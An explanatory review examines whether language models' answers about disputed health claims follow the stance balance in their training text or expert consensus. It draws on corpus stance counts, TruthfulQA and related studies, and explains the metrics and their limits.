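# Do language models' health answers follow online discourse or scientific consensus, and how can this be measured?

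## What it would mean for a chatbot to follow discourse or consensus

Large language models, the programs underneath chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn about health from text that mixes research papers and official advice with advertising, blogs and forum posts. When these sources conflict, it is not obvious which ones a chatbot will follow. Consider the question "Does fluoridated drinking water cause cancer?" A chatbot could reply that research has linked fluoride to cancer and that careful households should filter their water. Or it could reply that researchers have looked for such a link for decades and found no good evidence of one at the levels water utilities use. The second reply matches expert opinion, but Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, estimated that in three large collections of training text, more than half of the documents that took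 a side on fluoride and cancer supported the link.

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from June 22 to 28, 2026, in which 34% said they ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, 22% to learn about treatments, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Use falls with age, from 44% of adults under 30 to 17% of those 65 and older. Among people who use chatbots for health, 47% find the information extremely or very helpful, and 5% find it unhelpful.

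Regular use is somewhat lower and has grown quickly. In a May 2026 poll by the health policy organization KFF (2026), 29% of US adults said they turn to AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024, and 44% had little or no confidence that they could tell true from false health information from a chatbot. *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, an undated spotlight from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, reports the biggest increases among first-time users and adults aged 45 and older. None of these figures measures how often people ask about disputed claims such as the one about fluoride. Pew's eight reasons concern symptoms, lab results, cost and convenience, and a question about whether a treatment works could fall under several of them.

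### How a chatbot is made and how it answers

A chatbot is a product, and the language model is the part of it that produces the text. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers.

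The probabilities first come from pretraining. Developers assemble a very large body of text, called a pretraining corpus, and have the model repeatedly predict the next word in it. After each batch of predictions, the training software slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next words more probable. Dolma, one of the few corpora open to inspection, holds about 2.3 trillion tokens. The companies behind the best-known chatbots do not publish their corpora.

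Pretraining does not label which sentences are true. If some pages continue "fluoride in drinking water" with a warning about tumors and others with a remark about tooth decay, the model learns to assign some probability to both. It also learns to use context, so a passage in the style of a journal abstract makes different continuations likely than one in the style of a wellness blog. A pretrained model can therefore reproduce either the expert position or the popular one, depending partly on the text it is given.

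In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples of good answers and on ratings of competing answers, which makes the kinds of answer that rate well more probable. This gives the chatbot its helpful manner and can also change its position on health. Raters who check answers against medical guidelines would push the model toward expert views, while raters who mainly reward agreeable answers might not. Post-training need not include medical material, and Jia and colleagues note that OLMo and Flan-T5, two models with open corpora, were tuned without specifically medical datasets. Such models' answers about fluoride presumably come mostly from pretraining.

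Many chatbots use retrieval, which means that the system turns the user's question into a search, fetches web pages or other documents, and gives the model passages from them before it answers. One reason is that training stops at some date. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that a model trained before a change in clinical guidance will present the old advice as confidently as settled knowledge. They add that search does not ensure that reliable medical evidence gets priority, and that a fluent summary of many pages can hide disagreement or gaps in the evidence. With retrieval, online text can influence the answer twice, first through training and again through the search results. The same model's answer may therefore agree with experts or contradict them, depending on which pages were retrieved.

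### Claims, stances and consensus

Comparing a chatbot's answers with online discourse or scientific consensus requires breaking health questions into health claims, which are single statements that can be supported or rejected. "Fluoridated water causes cancer" is a health claim. "Fluoride is dangerous" is too vague, because almost anything is dangerous at some dose, and two people who agree on every fact could still disagree about whether the statement is true.

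A text's stance on a claim is whether it supports the claim, rejects it or does neither. The last category is larger than one might expect, because a page can contain the words "fluoride" and "cancer" without connecting them. Jia and colleagues found that many of these documents were low-quality pages, such as long lists of terms. They therefore counted only the documents that take a side on a claim and calculated the share that support it, which can be called the support ratio.

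Online discourse can be measured as the distribution of stances on a claim across a specified body of public online text. The body of text has to be named because the result depends on it. For the claim that magnet therapy helps arthritis, the support ratio was 54% in one of the three corpora and 95% in another. A support ratio doesn't measure public opinion, because it gives a forum post the same weight as a systematic review and doesn't account for how many people read either. It also differs from the number of supporting documents. Dolma contains an estimated 46,000 documents that support a link between vaccines and autism, far more than support a link between fluoride and cancer, but more than twice as many reject the vaccine link.

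Scientific consensus on a claim is the position that most qualified researchers share, as shown by systematic reviews, guidelines or expert surveys. It does not require unanimity, and it can change over time. If a guideline changes after a model's training ends, the model may repeat the earlier consensus. A grader using the new guideline will mark that answer wrong, although the model has not followed popular opinion in any ordinary sense.

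An evidence grade records how certain the evidence for a claim is, which is different from how much experts agree. GRADE, a rating system widely used by guideline writers, has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Certainty and agreement often go together, but not always. For example, experts may largely agree that the trials of a supplement are too few and too poor to settle whether it works. The consensus is then that nobody knows, so a confident "yes" or "no" departs from it. Any study of chatbot answers also needs a reference standard, which is the source or procedure used to decide which answer counts as correct. Choosing one becomes difficult when agencies disagree.

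Online discourse and scientific consensus are not separate influences on a model, because much of the text that expresses the consensus is online and in the training corpus. Jia and colleagues traced the sources of documents in the Dolma corpus and found the medical abbreviation for high blood pressure in a research paper, a diet sheet for patients, a site selling blood pressure monitors, a pharmacist's personal website and a veterans' forum. Across two sets of such clinical abbreviations, research publications were the largest single source, with a median share of 46% in one set and 33% in the other. Those shares describe technical vocabulary and would probably be lower for a popular controversy, but they show that research literature makes up a substantial part of the text models are trained on.

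Online discourse and scientific consensus also overlap because journalists report new guidelines, bloggers quote them, and health agencies publish pages rebutting false claims that have spread. On most claims, the majority of online text can therefore be expected to agree with the majority of experts. A model that simply followed the bulk of its training text would often sound like a well-informed doctor, and a model that sides with experts has not necessarily drawn on anything outside online text. All of these models learn from such text, and the dispute is over which part of it prevails in the answer when the parts conflict.

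### Two hypotheses and their predictions

The outcome to predict is the endorsement rate, the share of a model's sampled answers that support a claim. If a researcher asks a model twenty times whether fluoride is linked to cancer and five answers support the link, the endorsement rate is 25%. Researchers generally have to ask the questions themselves because they can't access real conversations. DeVerna and colleagues describe a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT about cutting chloride from his diet, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide, and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors could not retrieve the conversation, so they could not establish what the chatbot had told him.

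Under the discourse hypothesis, a model's endorsement rate rises and falls with the support ratio in a specified body of online text, regardless of the experts' position. If experts reject two claims equally firmly but one is much more popular online, the model should endorse the popular one more often. Under the consensus hypothesis, the endorsement rate depends on the experts' position and does not change with the support ratio, so online popularity should not make the model more likely to endorse a false claim.

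The table below shows what each hypothesis predicts for four kinds of claim. The percentages are support ratios from Jia and colleagues, and ranges show the lowest and highest values across the three corpora.

| | Experts support the claim | Experts reject the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Most online text supports the claim** | "The MMR vaccine is safe and effective at preventing measles" (83%, Dolma only). Both hypotheses predict endorsement. | "Fluoridated drinking water causes cancer" (56–75%). Discourse predicts endorsement; consensus predicts rejection. |
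| **Most online text rejects the claim** | "Electroconvulsive therapy is effective for severe depression" (an illustration, with no measured ratio). Discourse predicts rejection; consensus predicts endorsement. | "Vaccines cause autism" (25–44%). Both hypotheses predict rejection. |

A chatbot that follows scientific consensus and one that follows online discourse would both say that vaccines do not cause autism, because most online text agrees with the evidence on this point. The same is true of whether the MMR vaccine prevents measles, and asking more questions of this kind would not show which one a chatbot follows. The two hypotheses predict different answers only on divergent claims, where most online text contradicts expert sources, such as claims about fluoride and electroconvulsive therapy.

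This holds as long as each claim gets a single verdict, for or against. Endorsement rates allow a somewhat finer comparison. Online text rejects the idea that vaccines contain microchips more heavily than it rejects a link between vaccines and autism, so under a strict reading of the discourse hypothesis, a model should endorse the microchip claim less often. But a difference between two low rates is hard to detect, and it could have other causes, such as one claim being more absurd. Claims on which discourse and consensus diverge separate the two hypotheses more clearly, so a statistical test has to include enough of them.

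The test also needs both false claims that most online text supports and accepted claims that most online text opposes. The electroconvulsive therapy example assumes that online text mostly opposes the treatment, which is a guess. Psychiatric guidelines recommend it for some severe depression, while films and many personal accounts dwell on coercion and memory loss. A count of stances might well show that most documents support it, in which case another example would be needed. Accepted claims that online text opposes are harder to find because researchers tend to start from lists of known falsehoods. All twelve keyword pairs in the main list of Jia and colleagues stand for disputed or debunked claims, and the MMR claim is an addition to that list.

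If a test includes no true claims that are unpopular online, a researcher could mistake caution for respect for the evidence. A chatbot that had learned to answer every striking health claim with "there is no good evidence for that" would be right about fluoride, magnets and microchips, but wrong about an effective treatment that sounds alarming. A chatbot that agrees with whatever the user seems to believe would endorse the fluoride claim and look as if it were following online discourse. Real models may also fall between the two hypotheses, influenced by both the experts' position and the support ratio, and the balance may differ between answers with and without retrieval.

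An overall accuracy score, the share of answers that agree with the reference standard, doesn't show whether a model follows online discourse or expert consensus. On a test of 100 claims, online text and experts might agree on 90 and disagree on 10. A model that always sides with the online majority gets the 90 right and the 10 wrong, so it scores 90%. A model that follows the experts but gets one claim in ten wrong, regardless of what is popular online, also scores 90%. On the 10 disputed claims, the first model gets none right and the second gets about nine.

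The score also depends on the mix of claims. If the same test had 50 divergent claims instead of 10, the majority-following model would drop to 50% without any change in its behavior, while the other would stay at about 90%. A high accuracy score suggests that people who ask the kinds of question in the test will mostly get accurate answers, but it is not enough to determine whether a model follows discourse or consensus. Determining this requires knowing the experts' position on each claim and the claim's support ratio in a named body of text, then examining separately the answers where the two conflict.

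## What the training text says about disputed health claims

Researchers can calculate a support ratio only for text they can search, and the training corpora of the best-known chatbots are unpublished. Jia and colleagues therefore used three open corpora: version 1.7 of Dolma (4.5 terabytes), version 1 of RedPajama (3 terabytes) and C4 (0.84 terabytes), an older collection of web pages. They matched each corpus with a freely available model. OLMo Instruct was trained on Dolma, and Flan-T5 on C4. They matched RedPajama with Alpaca, which is based on Meta's LLaMA. LLaMA's exact training text is not public, but RedPajama is an open reproduction of it. They could then count the documents for and against a claim and question a model trained on the same or similar text.

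### How to count stances in a corpus

The researchers represented each of their twelve claims by a pair of keywords, such as "vaccines" and "autism". They looked up the pairs with What's In My Big Data (WIMBD), a search tool from the Allen Institute for AI. WIMBD counts and retrieves the documents that contain given terms, regardless of capitalization.

For each claim, the researchers collected up to 100 documents in which the two keywords appeared within 200 characters of each other, because a page can contain both keywords without connecting them. OpenAI's GPT-4o then labeled each document's stance on the claim as supporting, opposing or unknown.

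Two figures come out of this. Let S be the number of labeled documents that support the claim, R the number that reject it and U the number that do neither. Let N be the number of documents in the corpus that contain both keywords, and c the share of the examined documents in which the keywords stand close together. Then:

support ratio = S / (S + R)

estimated supporting documents = S / (S + R + U) × c × N

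Suppose a corpus has 10,000 documents with both keywords (the numbers here are invented). The software examines 400 of them and finds 100 that pass the distance test, so c, the fraction that pass, is 0.25. Of those 100, the labeling model marks 30 as supporting the claim, 50 as rejecting it and 20 as neither. The support ratio is 30 / (30 + 50), or 37.5%. The estimated number of supporting documents is 0.30 × 0.25 × 10,000, or 750. If the corpus were ten times larger with the same mix of documents, the estimate would rise to 7,500 and the ratio would stay at 37.5%.

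Both figures depend on the stance labels. Jia and colleagues compared GPT-4o's judgments about medical abbreviations with those of two human annotators and found 98% agreement on 50 examples, but they report no such check for the stance labels. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) gives some idea of the likely error from a related task. It tested 21 language models on 390 Reddit posts that humans had already labeled for cancer misinformation. GPT-5.5, a much newer model than GPT-4o, did best, with an F1 score of 0.896, where 1 would mean no missed cases and no false alarms. Labeling errors equally common in both directions pull a support ratio toward 50%. If the labeling model reversed one stance in ten, a claim that no document supported would still show a ratio of 10%. Some measured ratios are as low as 4%, so reversals must have been at least that rare for some claims.

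### What the counts show

The table gives seven of the twelve claims, in order of their support ratio in Dolma.

| Claim | Dolma: support ratio | Dolma: estimated supporting documents | C4: support ratio | RedPajama: support ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet therapy helps arthritis | 66% | 330 | 95% | 54% |
| Fluoridated water causes cancer | 61% | 5,000 | 75% | 56% |
| Gerson therapy treats cancer | 52% | 7,200 | 50% | 57% |
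| Antiperspirant causes breast cancer | 43% | 1,800 | 54% | 47% |
| Vaccines cause autism | 31% | 46,000 | 44% | 25% |
| Ivermectin treats COVID | 30% | 27,000 | no figure | 35% |
| Vaccines contain microchips | 4% | 330 | 4% | 10% |

Gerson therapy is a regimen of special diet, juices and coffee enemas promoted as a cancer treatment. The claim about it is one of only three with a ratio above 50% in Dolma. On the other nine, most documents that take a side agree with the experts, even though the researchers chose the claims for being disputed or debunked.

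Dolma contains about 330 documents that support magnet therapy and about 330 that support the claim that vaccines contain microchips. Supporting documents make up two thirds of those that take a side on magnet therapy, but only one in twenty-five of those that take a side on microchips. Mostly believers write about magnet therapy, whereas many people have written to rebut the microchip claim.

Because GPT-4o labeled at most 100 documents per claim, each ratio has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and more where many documents took no side. Fluoride's 61% in Dolma is probably a true majority. Gerson therapy's 52% could be anywhere from the low forties to the low sixties, so it is better to treat Dolma as evenly split on it.

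Some of the C4 figures are unreliable. MMS, a bleach that some sellers promote as a cure for autism, has a ratio of 58% in C4, but this is based on an estimated eight supporting documents, and the ratios in Dolma and RedPajama are 6% and 5%. C4 also predates the pandemic, so it has no text about COVID, and most of the pages that matched the keywords for masks and low oxygen were about unrelated things such as spa treatments.

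The researchers had GPT-4o classify each supporting document as one of nine types of source, based on its web address and first 5,000 characters. Most of the supporting text in Dolma came from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, and very little came from peer-reviewed research, clinicians' forums or medical encyclopedias. Jia and colleagues suggest that developers might filter their training text by source type. The effect of such a filter is hard to predict, because the paper has no matching breakdown for the documents that reject the claims. News sites and blogs also publish rebuttals, and a filter that removed those too could leave the ratio of supporting to rejecting documents unchanged or even raise it.

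The researchers examined one accepted claim, about the MMR vaccine. Of the documents in Dolma that take a side on it, 17% reject it, and anecdotes account for most of this opposition.

### Whether the models' answers followed the ratios

The researchers asked four general models (OLMo Instruct, Flan-T5, Alpaca and LLaMA 3.1 Instruct) a direct question about each claim, such as "Is there any evidence that chelation therapy treats cancer?" They did not match LLaMA 3.1 Instruct with any corpus. The models denied the claim in 85% of answers, supported it in 10% and stayed neutral in 4%. These percentages are consistent with 41, 5 and 2 of 48 answers, or one answer per model per claim. Models with extra medical training did no better, supporting the claim in 17% of their answers. Both groups supported the claims more often when the question assumed they were true.

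The 85% doesn't favor either hypothesis, because the experts and most of the text in Dolma both reject nine of the twelve claims. The claims about fluoride and magnet therapy are more informative. Jia and colleagues report that these two have the highest ratios across the corpora, and that none of OLMo Instruct, Flan-T5 and Alpaca denied either one. The discourse hypothesis predicts this result, though it covers only two claims.

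Appendix E of the paper tests the relationship across the whole list. The researchers gave each answer 0 points for a denial, 1 for a neutral reply and 2 for support, then added the points for the direct question and the one that took the claim for granted, so each claim could score from 0 to 4 for each model. The rank correlation between these scores and the support ratio was 0.28, where 1 would mean that the two put the claims in the same order and 0 that they were unrelated. The correlation with the estimated number of supporting documents was −0.20. The researchers call neither correlation strong. With twelve claims, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.59 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Even with 36 data points, one for each claim and model, it would have to reach about 0.33.

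They also split the claims into halves with lower and higher ratios. OLMo's average score rose from 0.33 in the lower half to 0.67 in the upper half, and Alpaca's rose from 0.5 to 1.5. When they split the claims by the number of supporting documents instead, OLMo averaged 0.5 in both halves and Alpaca's average fell from 1.33 to 0.67. If each half held six claims, OLMo's difference under the ratio split is two points, the value of a single supportive answer. Alpaca's is six points, which is somewhat firmer evidence, although its ratios come from a reproduction of its training text. The scores combine the two kinds of question, so they can't show how well the ratio predicts answers to direct questions alone.

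Gerson therapy has the highest ratio of all twelve claims in RedPajama, but it is uncertain whether it fits the pattern because the paper doesn't report the answers about it separately. OLMo's totals allow a guess. If OLMo failed to deny the fluoride and magnet claims under both kinds of question, those two claims account for at least four points, which is the total for the upper half. Gerson therapy, also in the upper half, would then have scored zero, meaning that OLMo rejected it both times. That would be an exception to the pattern, but a mild one because Dolma is fairly evenly divided on the therapy. If the remark about fluoride and magnets covers only one kind of question, OLMo may have given Gerson therapy some support too.

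These findings rest on limited evidence. One researcher classified every answer by hand, with no second rater to check for mistakes or review borderline cases. Each model answered each question only once, though it might answer differently if asked again. OLMo Instruct, Flan-T5 and Alpaca are several years old and have 7 to 11 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The main list also lacks accepted but unpopular claims, which a full test needs.

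### Why the ratio may matter more than the count

The ratio's advantage over the count is plausible, though the evidence for it is thin. Earlier research had linked models' accuracy to the count. According to Jia and colleagues, Kandpal and colleagues found in 2023 that a model's ability to answer trivia questions was directly linked to the number of relevant documents in its training data. Jia and colleagues found the same for medical abbreviations. The more documents used an abbreviation in its clinical sense, the more often the models expanded it correctly, with rank correlations between 0.56 and 0.72.

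Additional documents about a medical abbreviation reinforce the same meaning, because hardly anyone writes that "HTN" does not stand for hypertension, but additional documents about a disputed claim may contradict it. In Dolma, about 100,000 documents reject a link between vaccines and autism, while 46,000 support it. For magnet therapy, 330 documents are supportive and only about 170 are opposed. Jia and colleagues conclude that models can repeat a false claim even if it is uncommon in the training text, as long as too few documents debunk it.

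Post-training is a competing explanation. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Health-related Queries with Presuppositions* (2023) closely examines answers in which early versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared to agree with a false health claim after a neutral question. The clear endorsements were of unpopular claims, which the researchers suggest developers' safety work may have overlooked. Well-known false claims attract both rebuttals on the web and attention from the people who correct chatbots. Either could explain why a model rejects the vaccine claim and accepts the one about magnets, and counting pretraining text alone can't show which explanation is right.

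A model won't necessarily state a fact that is in its training text, either. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 2, a later model from the same family, about common subjects and about subjects that occur exactly once in its training text. For the rare facts, a simple classifier reading the model's internal activity picked out the right information 84% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 54% of the time. The gap was smaller in larger models. There may be a similar gap for rarely mentioned health claims, so a few sound documents might affect a small model's internal activity without changing its answer.

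### Why a corpus, a forum and a search page differ

The ratios above describe three filtered corpora and would probably differ for Reddit or a page of Google results. Developers discard most of the text they collect when they build a corpus. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), Dolma began as about 200 terabytes of raw text, and 85.3% of the finished corpus comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Medical pages are a small part of such collections. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) applied a medical filter to three newer web corpora and kept less than 10% of each. It also reports that commercial pages dilute the medical content further.

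General-purpose quality filters can remove a lot of health text. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes a web corpus of 24 trillion tokens with labels for subject matter. Its medical portion has 433 billion tokens, and adding a widely used quality filter cuts that to 205 billion. If the discarded text supports claims about fluoride or magnets more or less often than the remaining text does, filtering changes the support ratio before training. Counting stances before and after filtering would show whether this happens.

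*Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Discourse and Sentiment on Reddit Before and After COVID-19* covers 2,801 posts and comments from 2016 to 2025, of which 51.7% were positive, 37.6% negative and 10.8% neutral. *Mapping the “X” Debate* finds that 37.4% of posts about water fluoridation on X, formerly Twitter, were negative and 34.4% were positive. These figures measure the emotional tone of posts, so they are not comparable with Dolma's 61% for fluoride and cancer. Someone can oppose fluoridation because of its cost, or because they dislike compulsory measures, without believing that it causes cancer. A parent who writes angrily about people who refuse the HPV vaccine may be counted as negative despite supporting the vaccine.

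Search results depend on the wording of the query and the search engine's ranking, and most users look only at the top results. *Parental Online Information Access and Childhood Vaccination Decisions in North America*, a review of earlier research, cites one study in which 41% of the first 100 sources from Google opposed vaccination. In another, which used neutral search terms, 24% of the first ten results opposed it on the American version of Google and 13% on the Canadian version. The two studies differed in more than the number of results they examined. Many results also take no position. *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions* (Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada, 2024) found that search engines correctly answered between 50% and 70% of 150 health questions. When they failed, it was often because many of the pages they returned did not address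 the question.

A chatbot that answers without searching the web has learned from something like the filtered corpus, so a ratio from Reddit or Google at best approximates the text it learned from. When a chatbot does search the web, its answers also depend on the pages it retrieves for the user's question. A study that finds no relationship between a model's answers and "what people say online" may therefore have counted text that the model neither learned from nor retrieved.

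### Newer counts and tools for tracing answers

The closest counts of stances in training text since the study by Jia and colleagues have dealt with politics. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) drew random samples from four pretraining and two post-training datasets and had a language model label each document's stance on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. Their score for an issue is the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by the sum of the two. This is the support ratio rescaled to run from −1 to 1, so a ratio of 61% corresponds to a score of 0.22.

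The researchers then collected 2,160 answers to each of 239 political statements. Across the eight issues, the average correlation between the models' positions and those in their training text was 0.88. This is far higher than the 0.28 for health claims, though the two are different kinds of correlation. The political study's larger number of answers and broader issues would reduce noise, and Ceron and colleagues also checked their labels against 200 human-annotated documents. The subject may matter too, because experts have not settled the right level of migration, so developers have less reason to use post-training to move a model's answers away from its training text on migration than on vaccines.

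A high correlation between a model's positions and a corpus doesn't show that the model took its positions from that corpus. The four pretraining datasets agreed with one another at an average of 0.96, so a model's positions would probably correlate well even with a dataset it had never seen. Jia and colleagues found the same problem with abbreviations, where a model's accuracy tracked the counts in other corpora about as well as those in its own. Ceron and colleagues say that their result is an association and doesn't show that changing the data would change the model.

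*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025) compares language models' positions on 32 US Supreme Court cases with both training text and public opinion. The researchers used WIMBD to find documents about the cases and had a model rate each document's support for the court's decision from 1 to 5. On a sample of 80 documents, these ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with human ratings. OLMo Instruct's positions had a correlation of 0.63 with its training text, Dolma, while most of the models showed no significant correlation with the opinions of surveyed Americans. One version of Llama 3 had a correlation of 0.53 with RedPajama, which stood in for its unpublished training text, and 0.48 with the views of Democrats, but a significance test showed that this difference could easily have been due to chance. The same design could compare the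 influence of discourse and consensus if the position of medical experts replaced the opinion survey.

The tools for such a count exist. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) relied on WIMBD's public index of Dolma 1.7, which was still in use in January 2026. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) instead introduced a tool, also called OLMoTrace, that takes a model's answer and searches the training text for passages that match it word for word. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied this tool to OLMo 2's answers to moral questions in English, and 96.4% of the documents it found came from pretraining. Some imbalance is expected whatever the source of the answers, because there is so much more pretraining text than post-training text.

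Exact matching can miss the sources of a health claim, because an answer can repeat the message of many blog posts in new words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found this problem in computer code, where OLMoTrace had trouble finding the source of passages longer than 15 tokens after the researchers renamed items in a program. A match can also mislead. The words "vaccines cause autism" occur both in pages that promote the claim and in pages that refute it, so a person or a model still has to read the passage to decide which it does.

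Newer and larger corpora can also be searched this way, but it takes a lot of computing. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, indexed the entire 7.4-trillion-token training corpus of OLMo 3, using 16 large computers for seven days and about 100 terabytes of storage. They counted how often 2,000 people, places, organizations, artworks and products appear in the corpus, then asked two OLMo models which of a pair was more popular. The models' rankings had an average correlation with the counts of 0.74 for the model with 7 billion parameters and 0.80 for the one with 32 billion. At least for popularity, the larger model followed its training text slightly more closely.

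A random sample like the one Ceron and colleagues drew would not work for most health claims. Politically engaged documents make up about 5% of pretraining text, so a random sample finds many of them, but a claim with 5,000 supporting documents would almost never turn up among half a million pages drawn from a corpus of this size. A new count for health claims would have to start from a keyword search, as Jia and colleagues did, and label many more than 100 documents per claim. Mozafari and colleagues plan to extend their own analysis to claims, among other subjects.

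## How training turns conflicting text into one answer

Dolma contains documents arguing for and against a link between fluoride and cancer, but a chatbot trained on it gives one answer at a time. That answer depends on the balance of the training text, post-training, and the wording of the conversation.

### Why prediction can reproduce a common falsehood

During pretraining, the model receives a penalty for each token, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a corpus repeats the question "Does fluoridated water cause cancer?" many times in identical surroundings, and the next word is "yes" in a share p of the cases and "no" in the rest. If the model gives "yes" a probability of q, its average penalty is:

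−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

This penalty is smallest when q equals p. If p is 61%, training pushes the model toward giving "yes" a probability of 61%. A model that gave the correct answer a probability of 99% would receive a larger penalty, because the formula compares the model's probabilities only with the text, not with the facts.

In this simple case, the model learns the proportion, and its answers then depend on how the software picks tokens. If the software draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, about 61% of the answers will be "yes". If it always takes the most probable token, a common setting in research, every answer will be "yes", even though the majority in the text was modest. The same model can therefore have an endorsement rate of about 61% or 100%.

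Real documents rarely repeat the same surroundings, and the surrounding text usually gives clues about who wrote it. A model that uses those clues predicts better, so its probability of "yes" behaves roughly like a weighted average over types of author:

P(yes | context) = sum over author types of P(type | context) × P(yes | type)

In an invented example, retailers write 60% of the documents that take a side on a claim about a supplement, and 90% of their documents support it. Researchers and health agencies write the other 40%, and 5% of theirs support it. The support ratio is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 56%. If the text so far resembles a patient leaflet, the model might put the chance that a retailer wrote it at 10%, and the probability that the continuation supports the claim falls to 13.5%. If the text resembles a product page and that chance is 95%, the same model trained on the same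 corpus gives a probability of about 86%.

A bare question gives few such clues. Hospitals, shops and forum users all publish questions followed by answers, and a pretrained model's reply depends on whose questions the wording most resembles.

### TruthfulQA and the effect of size

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested whether models repeat common misconceptions. It calls a false answer an imitative falsehood if the training text makes that answer likely. Other mistakes, such as getting a long multiplication wrong, happen because the model has learned too little. The test has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health. OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that coughing can help stop a heart attack and that cracking your knuckles a lot may give you arthritis. The best model gave true answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

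Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. Lin and colleagues had expected this, since a model that predicts human text better should also reproduce human errors better. The table shows the results for GPT-3.

| Version of GPT-3 | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
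| 175 billion parameters | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| 175 billion, with a prompt encouraging truthfulness | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| 175 billion, with a prompt encouraging falsehoods | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% |

Part of the decline with size comes from the scoring. Lin and colleagues counted "I have no comment" as true because it asserts nothing false, and the small model gave more uninformative answers. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose slightly with size. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version of the test, which did not allow vague answers.

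Lin and colleagues had also dropped questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which lowered that model's score. The decline still appeared on the 380 questions they had not filtered this way. When they changed one to three words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones, so the form of the questions did not cause the decline. Imitation is a good explanation for this pattern, but it is an inference, because they did not count how often the false answers appeared in the training text.

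The last two rows of the table are better evidence of cause, because they describe the same trained model and differ only in the text before the question. The share of true answers is 12.5% in one row and 58.1% in the other. Much of the difference comes from noncommittal replies, although the share of answers that were both true and informative also doubled.

The decline in truthfulness with size did not hold for later models. Lin and colleagues added results for newer systems in an appendix, and truthfulness rose with size among the largest models from three developers. OpenAI had tuned its InstructGPT on human preferences, and DeepMind had filtered Gopher's training text more heavily for scientific sources. Anthropic had trained its model to behave as if every conversation began with a request for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Without this training, Anthropic's model showed the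 same decline as GPT-3. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) report in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that a 2022 follow-up by Wei and colleagues found that truthfulness fell and then rose as models grew.

Pretraining alone doesn't reliably separate what is true from what sounds true. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested copies of two open models, OLMo 3 and Apertus, saved at many points during pretraining. The prompt gave correctly labeled examples of obviously true and false statements, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan" (false). The model then had to label surprising truths and common misconceptions. Its accuracy repeatedly rose and fell between saved copies, even after trillions of tokens of training, while its scores on standard tests stayed steady.

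Because the developers had shuffled the training text, the mix of documents stayed about the same throughout, so a support ratio could not explain these swings. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and superficial ways of solving a task compete for limited capacity in the model, and that the latest batch of text may affect which one prevails. Two studies that test the same open model on health myths may therefore get different results if they use copies saved at different points in its training run.

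### The persona hypothesis

Joshi and colleagues suggest how a model could distinguish truth from falsehood without labels. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the BBC and a medical journal agree on many facts and write in somewhat similar ways. A model can predict their text better by treating them as one kind of speaker, which the researchers call a truthful persona. Given a question, the model infers which persona fits the context and answers in that persona's manner. The researchers define truthful text as text consistent with facts that most experts in a field accept, which is close to scientific consensus.

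Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues found a related mechanism in a single-layer model (*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, 2025). They trained it on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false statements with other false ones, so telling true from false helped the model predict what came next. The model memorized individual facts within a few training steps and learned to separate true from false only much later.

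Joshi and colleagues used TruthfulQA to look for personas in Alpaca. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity as it processed a question, before it began to answer. The classifier predicted whether the answer would be true, with an F1 score of about 65%, which is better than chance but far from reliable. It may have been detecting the question's style or a false assumption in it.

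They then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the questions. On the remaining questions, the share of true answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automated grader, and from 32% to 58% according to human graders. The questions were factually unrelated, so learning that blood type does not influence personality could not have taught the model anything about the climate. Fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary trivia did not help.

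However, the model may have partly learned to answer "no". Many TruthfulQA questions assume something false, and the researchers acknowledge that "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, the share of true answers rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

To find out what in the training text could produce a persona, Joshi and colleagues trained a very small model on artificial equations. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, such as addition and subtraction, so combining 3 and 2 could correctly give 5 or incorrectly give 1. Every equation began with a label for its author.

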